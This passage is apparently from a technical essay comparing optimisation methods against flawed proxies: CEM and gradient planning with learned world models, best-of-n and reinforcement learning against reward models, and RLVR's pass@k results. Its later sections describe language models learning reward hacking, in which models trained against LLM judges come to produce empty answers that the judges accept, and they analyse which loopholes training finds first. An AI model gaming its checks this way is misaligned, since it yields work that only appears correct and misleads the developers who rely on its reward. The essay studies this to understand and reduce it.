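Random shooting draws n plans from a fixed distribution, runs each through the model and picks the one with the best predicted score. It is best-of-n with plans as candidates, so it does badly when plans contain many numbers.

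The cross-entropy method (CEM) also starts by drawing plans at random, usually from a normal distribution with a separate mean and spread for each number in the plan. It scores the plans with the model and keeps the best few, called the elites. It then resets each mean and spread to match the elites, draws new plans from the resulting distribution and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns either the best plan it has seen or the final mean.

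Gradient descent works on a single plan. It runs the plan through the model, calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted score, adjusts all the actions at once and repeats. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) counts one gradient as three rollouts, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

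### The arithmetic of repeated refitting

Suppose a planner can run 1,000 rollouts. Random shooting would reach about the top 1 in 1,000 of plans. CEM could instead run five rounds of 200, refitting to the top tenth after each round. If every refit were perfect, the second round would draw only from the top tenth of all plans, the third from the top hundredth and the fifth from the top 1 in 10,000. The best of the last 200 would be at about the top 1 in 2 million of all plans, and random shooting would need about two million rollouts to match it.

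Smaller rounds would do even better if each refit were perfect. Fifty rounds of 20 plans, with two elites each, would reach the top 5 in 10⁵¹ with the same 1,000 rollouts. This relies on the same assumption as pure adaptive search, that drawing from the better candidates takes no extra work. In practice, two elites contain far too little information to describe the region of better plans.

Even with many elites, a normal distribution can describe that region badly. Suppose a robot has to steer around an obstacle, and it gets past only if its steering value is within 0.1 of −1 (left) or +1 (right). If half the elites pass on each side, the refitted distribution has a mean of 0, which steers straight at the obstacle, and a standard deviation of about 1. Only about 10% of the new plans get past. Over several rounds, small chance differences will probably shift the distribution towards one side,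 and CEM may then stop sampling plans on the other side, even if the best plan is there.

The spread can also collapse too early. Suppose the score rises steadily with a single number in the plan. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, but its standard deviation is only 0.41 times the original. The first refit moves the mean up by 1.76 of the original standard deviations, the second by 0.72 and the third by 0.30. The total rise never exceeds 3.0, while the best of 1,000 random plans from the original distribution averages 3.24 above its mean.

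A plan made up of many numbers can behave differently. If the score is the sum of 100 independent numbers with equal influence, selection hardly narrows the spread of any one of them. CEM also draws each number separately, which mixes good parts from different elites, as recombination does in breeding. Five rounds of 200 plans then reach more than nine standard deviations above the original mean, compared with about five for the "perfect" refit, which only selects whole plans from the original distribution. CEM can do worse than random shooting or far better than the idealised arithmetic, depending on how the parts of a plan combine.

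Engineers can slow the collapse by setting a minimum spread, as Cai and colleagues did, or by adjusting the spread more slowly than the mean. Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*, compared several planners on six simulated robot tasks, with 2,048 plans per round. On two of the hardest, making a humanoid stand up and a four-legged robot walk, CEM did better when it moved the spread only a tenth of the way towards the elites' spread each round. Across all six tasks, CEM and a close relative that also adapts its spread performed best. They beat predictive sampling, which draws plans around the best one so far and never changes the spread.

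### Success rates and computing time

Researchers argued for early deep-learning planners by showing how little experience they needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) combined CEM with several networks that each predicted the effects of actions. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, this system needed 8 times fewer steps in the environment than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO, two methods that learn to act without a world model. However, the planner needs extra computation before each action.

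*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares CEM and gradient descent using the same kind of world model, one that predicts compressed descriptions of camera images. In Push-T, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. In PointMaze and Wall, it has to find a way through a maze or a door, and in Reacher an arm has to touch a target. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task. The last two columns show gradient descent after two kinds of extra training for the model, both discussed below as remedies.

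| Task | CEM | Gradient descent | Gradient, model retrained on its plans | Gradient, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 92% | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 82% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Reacher | 66% | 42% | not tested | 76% |

For each plan, CEM used 9,000 rollouts, in 30 rounds of 300, and kept the best 30 from each round. Gradient descent took 100 steps, which Cai and colleagues count as equivalent to about 300 rollouts. On one A100 processor, a Push-T plan took between seconds and a couple of minutes with gradient descent, and between a few minutes and over half an hour with CEM, depending on the settings. If every refit were perfect, 30 such rounds would reach about the top 3 in 10³² of plans. CEM still failed in 8% to 34% of trials, so either its refits were far from perfect or the model scored plans wrongly.

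Longer plans are harder for both methods. In Push-T, a successful plan often has to move away from the goal first, and a search that only follows the slope can get stuck before it finds the detour. Gradients also become unstable, because the effect of an early action passes through every later step. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues prove this for a simple linear system in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026). If actions can cause a disturbance that the system multiplies by λ > 1 at each step, the curvature of the landscape grows at least in proportion to λ^(2(T−1)) for a plan of T steps. If the disturbance grows by 10% per step, that factor is about 11,000 for a 50-step plan, and gradient descent has to make correspondingly smaller updates to remain stable.

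Their alternative, GRASP, treats the intermediate states as extra unknowns, so it can adjust all parts of the plan in parallel without running the model through the whole plan each time. It also adds random noise to the states to escape local optima, and sometimes takes ordinary gradient steps on the full plan. The next table gives their Push-T results over 500 trials, with the median computing time.

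| Steps in plan | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% in 1.3 s | 99.2% in 0.5 s | 100% in 1.5 s |
| 30 | 76.0% in 23.6 s | 69.0% in 25.3 s | 75.2% in 9.1 s |
| 50 | 30.2% in 96.2 s | 37.6% in 76.3 s | 43.4% in 15.2 s |
| 80 | 2.8% in 132.2 s | 6.4% in 161.3 s | 10.4% in 58.9 s |

CEM does at least as well as the gradient methods on short plans but worse on long ones. This fits the general rule that feedback about direction helps more in higher dimensions. However, Psenka and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal *in the learned model*, so a plan that works only because the model is wrong counts as a success. Gradient descent may find more of these plans than CEM does.

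### Plans that exploit the model's errors

The model's prediction is a proxy score, and the true value is what happens when the robot acts. A stronger search finds better plans, but it also finds more plans whose predicted scores are too high. Agrawal and colleagues measured this error by running each plan in both the model and the simulator, then subtracting the predicted distance to the goal from the actual distance. On 50 PointMaze trials, gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the actual one, so the gap grew as the search continued. CEM reduced both distances and left almost no gap.

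Psenka and colleagues show how a gradient can exploit a model. They used the gradient to make very small changes to states far from the goal. The model then predicted that the robot would reach the goal in a single step without doing anything. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Adding a faint pattern to a picture of a cauliflower can make a classifier label it an artichoke.

The PointMaze result resembles what Garrabrant feared, since local search on the proxy found plans that scored well for the wrong reasons. But CEM, which is also an adaptive search, didn't have this problem on this task. This is plausibly because CEM moves towards regions where many of its samples score well. Few samples land in a narrow region where the model is wrong, whereas following a gradient can lead straight into it. A proper test of Garrabrant's question would compare plans from both methods that have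 the same predicted distance.

A model that ranks plans badly can still mislead CEM. Cai and colleagues tested four learned models on two simulated robots, a walker and a running cheetah. By the fourth round of CEM, the models ordered only 50.3% of pairs of plans correctly for the walker and 52.3% for the cheetah, where guessing would give 50%. The spread kept shrinking anyway, so CEM was concentrating on a region that the models could hardly pick out.

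For one of these models, they then replaced the first round's elites with the 32 plans that did best in the simulator, and used the model's scores for every later choice. The final plan was better in all 12 tests. The average improvement was 0.33 for the walker and 0.77 for the cheetah, in units of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the first round's true scores. A wrong ranking in random shooting affects only which plan wins, but in CEM it also affects which plans the model scores next.

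Cai and colleagues also measured how often a better predicted score led to better results. They applied gradient steps to the eight best plans in each round of CEM and compared this with spending the same number of rollouts on extra random plans. They used 52 trained models covering 32 movement tasks. In a preliminary test, gradient steps had improved the predicted score on 51 of them. Before the main comparison, they set apart the ten models with the largest predicted improvements. On those ten, gradient steps raised the robot's actual reward by an average of 67.8 points (95% confidence interval 31.9 to 103.6). One humanoid, for example, went from 490 to 616 points. On the other 42, the average gain was 0.2 points (interval −2.9 to 3.4).

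Nine of the ten models controlled a simulated humanoid or dog, whose plans contain 63 or 114 numbers. Gradients may help on these tasks because the plans have so many dimensions, but the tasks also differ from the rest in other ways. Although the budgets were equal, a decision took 41 milliseconds with gradient steps and 8 without, because a processor can run many random plans at once but has to calculate gradient steps one after another.

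### Remedies

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the mistakes that the planner exploits. Agrawal and colleagues ran gradient descent's plans in the simulator and trained the model further on the recorded outcomes. This raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but made no difference on Push-T or Wall, and the gap between predicted and actual distance did not shrink. They conclude that wider data alone won't make gradient planning reliable.

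Adversarial training worked better. For each recorded step, it calculates a small change to the state and action that would increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the correct next state despite that change. This smoothed the landscape and reduced the gap, and gradient descent matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in the table. The method also needs no simulator. The lead over CEM is less certain than it looks, because 98% against 92% on PointMaze is a difference of three trials in 50. The paper also reports CEM's results on these four tasks only with the original model, so the table doesn't show whether adversarial training would have improved CEM too.

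Other remedies change the planner or how it scores plans. Chua and colleagues used several networks instead of one, so a plan that scores well because of an error in one network may still score poorly on the others. GRASP ignores the gradients through the states, which had made the model predict instant success, and uses only those through the actions. On 40-step Push-T plans, this raised success inside the model from 46.6% to 59.0%. But Psenka and colleagues also prove that no smooth score can ignore the state gradients entirely and still have exactly the physically possible plans as its optima. GRASP therefore needs occasional ordinary gradient steps, without which its success rate fell to 1.6%.

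## Optimising against a learned reward model

Just as planners can exploit errors in a learned model of the world, language models can exploit errors in a learned model of people's preferences, called a reward model. To build one, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a network to predict the choice. They can then maximise its score with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning, an adaptive search that repeatedly draws answers, scores them and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods maximise the same proxy score, so researchers can compare the true value of each method's answers at equal scores, as Garrabrant proposed.

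### A gold model in place of people

Measuring true value takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score as the true value. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then maximised each proxy's score with best-of-n, for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats of KL divergence), and with the reinforcement-learning method PPO. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

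This pattern is an average over many questions, and results for single questions are more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is evidently fallible too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how well the proxies imitate the gold model under optimisation, and real reward models may also differ from people in ways that it doesn't capture.

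Simple formulas fit the averages well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, whose average score is set to 0. For best-of-n, the gold score is

d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ between the methods, and b also depends on the proxy. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b), where the second term cancels half the gain from the first. It returns to 0 at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would be gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The formula for reinforcement learning returns to 0 at 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, so it declines more gradually after the peak.

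Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning wasn't tested as strictly, and it can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b for both methods, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve it. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

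Gao and colleagues explain part of this gap with a model of noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. As the proxy score rises, the expected true value then rises by a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the proxy score, so it is one half if the noise varies as much as the true value. Under this model the expected true value never falls as the proxy score rises, so such noise cannot explain why the gold score declined. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after extra length stops helping.

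### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and before the gold score began to fall. OpenAI notes that a nat of KL divergence is therefore not equivalent across the two methods.

KL divergence counts every change in a policy, whether or not the change affects the score. Suppose reinforcement learning changes a model's style so that wherever the original model chose between two words with equal probability, the new one picks the first word 66% of the time. This adds about 0.05 nats per word, or about 10 nats over a 200-word answer. That is as much as picking the best of 60,000 answers, even if the style has no effect on the score. Best-of-n can't increase KL divergence in this way, because it changes the probability of an answer only according to its rank by score.

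The extra KL divergence in reinforcement learning seems to come from the policy moving fairly steadily in some direction rather than wandering randomly. Gao and colleagues found that this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the number of steps. If the policy had moved in a new random direction at each step, KL divergence would have grown more slowly, in proportion to the number of steps. Much of the policy's movement did little to improve either score.

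They conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking a single method but shouldn't be used to compare different ones. This counts against Garrabrant's idea of converting every optimiser's work into bits, at least if the bits are measured by KL divergence. By that measure, a policy that has changed its style at random may look as heavily optimised as the best of 60,000 samples.

The two methods look much more alike when their gold scores are plotted against their proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needs a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score. Later, its gold score peaks higher than best-of-n's ever does, so its answers at that peak must be better than any best-of-n winners with the same average proxy score.

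At equal proxy scores, local search did slightly worse than sampling early on, as Garrabrant feared, and better later. Garrabrant proposed comparing individual candidates with the same proxy score, but Gao and colleagues compared averages. Two groups of answers can have the same average proxy score but different spreads, and if the gold score falls among answers with the very highest proxy scores, the group with more of those answers will do worse. This difference in spread could by itself explain the gap between the curves.

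The methods also differ in when they use computation. Best-of-n generates n answers to every new question, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning needs only one. With WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers beat its reinforcement-learning model. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because the system could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

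### Exponential reweighting

The resemblance at equal proxy scores has a theoretical explanation. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model, so that reinforcement learning maximises

average reward − KL/t,

where a larger t means a weaker penalty. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the exact solution, which they credit to earlier researchers. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(t·r), where r is the answer's reward, and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. With t = 2, an answer that scores one point more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it as before.

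If w is the reweighted distribution, the objective for any policy equals (ln Z − KL)/t, where KL is the policy's KL divergence from w. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the policy is w, so w maximises the objective.

Best-of-n also reweights answers exponentially, because it multiplies the probability of an answer of rank F by nFⁿ⁻¹, which equals n·e^((n−1)·ln F). The resulting policy is exactly the one that penalised reinforcement learning would ideally reach if t were n−1 and the reward were the logarithm of the answer's rank instead of its score.

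When scores are normally distributed, using ranks instead of scores makes little difference to the average. Exponentially reweighting normal scores moves the whole distribution up by t standard deviations and gives a KL divergence of t²/2 nats, so the average rises by √(2·KL) standard deviations. No policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher average score. The table compares this limit with best-of-n, in standard deviations above the mean.

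| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n | Highest possible average at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.86 | 5.06 |

Best-of-n reaches at least 92% of the limit in every row. The limit is the score of an ideal optimiser, and it rises in proportion to the square root of KL divergence. This explains why Gao and colleagues used that square root to measure distance.

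Soft best-of-n connects the two policies by drawing n answers and picking one at random, with probability proportional to e^(t·r). As t grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n, and as n grows with t fixed, it approaches the exponentially reweighted policy. Aminian and colleagues find that this softer choice reduces exploitation of the proxy's errors, especially when the proxy is poor.

Garrabrant's question has an answer in the ideal case of exponential reweighting. The factor e^(t·r) depends only on an answer's score, so two answers to the same question with equal scores keep their relative odds from the base distribution. Best-of-n has the same property. For a single question, perfect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would therefore produce the same mix of answers at each proxy score as best-of-n, and so the same average true value at that score.

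Even in the ideal case, the two methods differ in how they distribute optimisation across questions. Best-of-n uses the same number of draws for every question and depends only on the ranks of the rewards, so tripling all the rewards for one question doesn't change which answer is selected. Exponential reweighting depends on the size of the rewards. If the scores for one question have three times the standard deviation of those for another, best-of-n raises the average score three times as much on the first question, while exponential reweighting raises it nine times as much. The ideal policy therefore changes most on questions where the proxy score varies most, which could be those where quality varies most or those where the proxy's errors are largest.

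### Where real training departs from the ideal

The theory assumes a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues used none in their main runs. Without a penalty, the optimal policy gives only answers with the highest possible proxy score, however rare they were in the base distribution. Real training never gets that far because developers stop it early and PPO limits how much the policy can change in each update. So the final policy depends on the path that training takes as well as on the rewards.

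In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Exponential reweighting can change the probability of each answer separately, but real training can't, because a network uses the same weights for all questions and reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of many others. Training also can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. These effects may change the odds between equally scored answers. The large KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs suggests that they did, because an ideal policy would have reached the same proxy scores with less KL divergence than best-of-n, and PPO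 needed far more.

During reinforcement learning, developers can also replace the proxy by collecting new human judgements on the current policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Best-of-n with a fixed reward model lacks this option. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new proxy, and the constants a and b stay the same, each stage adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold score. Together the stages add d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k, which is b·d·log k more than a single proxy would give. They didn't test this, and the formula must fail when the stages become very short.

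### Garrabrant's experiment on small networks

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran Garrabrant's proposed experiment soon after he described it in 2019. For the true value, they used a neural network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. They first trained it on random data, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could learn them easily. The proxy was a network of the same design that they trained to match the true value at 50 random points.

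They then drew a million random points and made a second set by moving each point 50 steps along the proxy's gradient. They sorted both sets into narrow bands of proxy score and compared the average true values within each band. Over ten repetitions, the moved points had fairly consistently lower true values than random points with the same proxy score.

As a check, they also made a set of points by repeatedly drawing 100 at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. At equal proxy scores, these points had the same true values as single random points, as the theory of best-of-n requires.

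Training the proxy to match the true value's *gradient* at the sampled points, rather than the true value itself, reversed the result. Points reached by following this proxy's gradient had higher true values than random points with the same proxy score.

The reversal makes sense because local search depends on the proxy's slope, and a proxy can be accurate at 50 points but have the wrong slope between them. If its slope is right near the starting points, a step that raises the proxy score usually raises the true value too. So what the proxy learned, and not only the search method, affects whether local search exploits it more than sampling does. Adversarial training probably helped planners for a similar reason.

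Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment is tiny, and it moves points along the proxy's gradient, whereas PPO uses only the scores of answers that the policy has produced. In this respect PPO is more like the cross-entropy method, which exploited the world model's errors less than gradient descent did on the PointMaze task. The three comparisons suggest that searches that use only the scores of their own samples stay closer to best-of-n than those that follow the proxy's gradient. This is only a reasonable guess, because the comparisons cover very different tasks.

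### Is best-of-n a good way to use a flawed proxy?

Best-of-n limits the effect of a flawed proxy because the factor nFⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the proxy's average error on ordinary answers is 0.001, its average error on the answers it ranks first out of 100 is at most 0.1. This protection weakens as n grows, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n makes the best use of its samples.

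Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how far the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of a better policy. They assume that the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is ε. They also use a coverage number C, which is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times as likely each one is as under the base distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about

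C/n + ε·√n.

As n grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include a bad answer that the proxy overrates. With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is smallest at n = 400, where it is 0.03. At n = 40,000 it is 0.2.

Huang and colleagues also prove that this is close to what happens in the worst case, so no choice of n lets best-of-n avoid it. The lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is about ε·√C, or 0.002 in the example. Their alternative achieves this by making an answer's probability rise in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. They tested both methods on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n, but did not fall with their method.

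Block later co-wrote a reply defending best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The paper replaces average true reward with win rate, the chance that an answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the base distribution. It measures the proxy's error by how often the proxy picks the wrong answer from a random pair. This is closer to how developers train and test reward models, since people usually compare answers rather than score them. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that uses samples from the base distribution, up to a logarithmic factor.

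The results differ because win rate ignores how bad a losing answer is. The proof that best-of-n falls short uses rare answers whose true reward is far from what the proxy predicts, and these hardly affect the win rate. Win rate, Sriraman and Block's measure, suits a chatbot that people judge by comparing answers. Average true reward is the better measure for a system whose rare failures could do serious harm, and the 2025 result still holds for that measure.

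According to both papers, best-of-n becomes vulnerable when n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the samples, ranked by the proxy, as quantilizers do. This makes no answer more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, however many samples are taken. An answer picked from the top tenth scores higher on the proxy than a fresh draw 95% of the time, the same as with best-of-19. But picking from the top tenth makes an answer at most about 10 times as likely, while best-of-19 can make it up to 19 times as likely.

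These theorems apply only to methods that draw all their samples from the fixed base distribution, so they don't settle whether reinforcement learning exploits a proxy more than best-of-n does.

### Which flaws training finds

Developers sometimes use a language model as a judge to check whether an answer matches the correct one, and some of these judges accept answers that contain no real work. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how training finds such flaws in a proxy, focusing on 14 known kinds of empty answer. They used the reinforcement-learning method GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward.

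Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step to get what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded empty answers of that kind per step. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

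Best-of-n would favour the same flaws at the start. When a judge only accepts or rejects, best-of-n can only pick at random among the accepted answers. Each kind of empty answer therefore wins in proportion to how often the model produces it and the judge accepts it, which gives the same ordering as exposure.

Reinforcement learning can exploit the flaw more heavily than best-of-n does. In the main runs, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92 empty answers per step, or 0.75% of all answers. In early training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems. If these rates were the same for every problem, such empty answers would make up about 4% of best-of-n's winners, whatever the value of n. Under reinforcement learning, an exploit could come to make up most of the model's answers.

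The likely reason is that best-of-n chooses after the judge's verdict, while the model has to choose before it. A correct answer and an accepted empty one receive the same reward, but on problems the model rarely solves, it can produce the same empty answer every time and can't reliably produce a correct one. In four additional runs, the judge accepted the winning kind of empty answer 61% or 69% of the time, so on hard problems it earned far more reward than honest attempts. On easy problems, where honest attempts usually earned the reward, the model didn't exploit the judge. Imperfect training clearly departs here from exponential reweighting, which would have raised the odds of correct and empty answers equally.

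Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In three of those four runs, a second kind of empty answer later replaced the first, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46. The judge accepted the second kind more often than the first, and this difference mattered most once the first was common. By then the model was no longer drawing from the original distribution, so measurements of that distribution couldn't predict the next exploit.

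Lyu and colleagues had to add empty answers to the model's earlier training data to get these results. Without them, only 19 of 174,760 answers were of these kinds, and the model learned no exploit within 300 training steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with deliberately biased judges. Two of its settings produced no exploitation, which the paper tentatively attributes to the behaviour those biases rewarded being too rare for training to find quickly.

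For rare flaws of this kind, best-of-n may even be the more dangerous method. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each exploit was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold. If the proxy scores a flawed answer above every honest one, best-of-n needs to draw it only once. At a rate of 19 in 174,760, the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers to a question would then almost certainly be flawed.

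## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Developers don't need a learned reward model when a program can check the answers. The program compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs code on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Training may reach solutions that the starting model would practically never have produced, or it may only make the starting model's rare solutions common. In the second case, best-of-n with enough samples from the starting model would solve the same problems.

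### Pass@k

Researchers compare the two models by their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. With a perfect checker, this is also the chance that best-of-n succeeds with n = k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

A solution with probability 1 in 1,000 has a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@100 of 9.5% and a pass@1,000 of 63%.

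Pass@k is an average over problems, so two models can be equal at k = 1 and far apart at large k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models, an erratic one that solves every problem half the time and a consistent one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the erratic model reaches 99.9% while the consistent one stays at 50%. If training makes an erratic model more consistent and also raises its pass@1, the two curves cross, and the trained model's lead at a few attempts becomes a deficit at many.

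Failing in k attempts doesn't prove that the starting model can't produce a solution, however large k is, because a language model normally gives every string of words some tiny probability. Saying that training gave the model new abilities therefore has to mean that it now solves problems the starting model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

### Training reinforces only what it samples

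Most of the studies below used GRPO, which draws a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that attempt's probability. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, they all get 0, and the problem has no direct effect on the weights.

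Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that a group of eight samples contains no success 43% of the time if the success rate is 10%, and 92.3% of the time if it is 1%. At a success rate of one in a million, only one group in 125,000 contains a success.

Zhou's training runs drew about two million attempts each. Spread evenly over 2,000 problems, that is 1,024 per problem. A one-in-a-million solution would then have a 0.1% chance of turning up during training, and a one-in-a-thousand solution would have a 64% chance. Even a run that spent all its attempts on one problem, as some searches on open problems do, would find the one-in-a-million solution only twice on average.

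Suppose the first success takes a million attempts on average, and each success doubles the solution's probability. The second success then takes 500,000 attempts on average and the third takes 250,000, so making the solution common takes about two million attempts in total. Feedback reduces the number of attempts needed for every success except the first, so until the first success, training on that problem alone is no better than best-of-n.

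### How training could go beyond its early samples

This calculation assumes that the success rate stays at one in a million until the first success. But training on other problems changes the same weights and may teach skills that the hard problem needs. Suppose a solution has six independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it succeeds once in a million attempts. If other problems each need only one of these steps, 57% of groups of eight attempts at them contain a success, so training can improve each step separately. Once the model gets each step right half the time, it solves the hard problem once in 64 attempts, and 12% of groups contain a success. Training can thus combine skills learned on different problems, as breeding combined improvements that had arisen separately.

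Skills do transfer in at least one simple setting. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions directly, without writing any reasoning. On one set of questions, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 21% to 34%, even though they had removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training.

They also sorted the training questions by how often the starting model had answered them correctly in 128 attempts. The questions it never answered correctly made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the full improvement. This is possible because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering a question correctly will fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time. The model makes more attempts during training, which reinforces the rare correct answers.

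However, the starting models could usually produce the same facts within k = 256 samples. Training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a harder set of questions that the starting models answered correctly only about 4% to 5% of the time. The transferred benefit seems to have been better access to facts that the models already produced occasionally.

### Where the starting model overtakes the trained one

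*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against new reach. It compares trained models with the models they were trained from. The starting models in mathematics were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and k went up to 128 on most of them and 1,024 on the hardest. The paper also covers programming and questions about pictures.

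The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models generally overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-weight starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives its results on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

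| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The same happened on the 2,000 problems used for training, where pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% and pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

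Yue and colleagues' figures contain exceptions to their claim that starting models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. When they compared six training algorithms at k = 256, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the starting model on MATH500. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three were slightly ahead and three were behind. The loss of coverage is clearer after longer training than in these comparisons.

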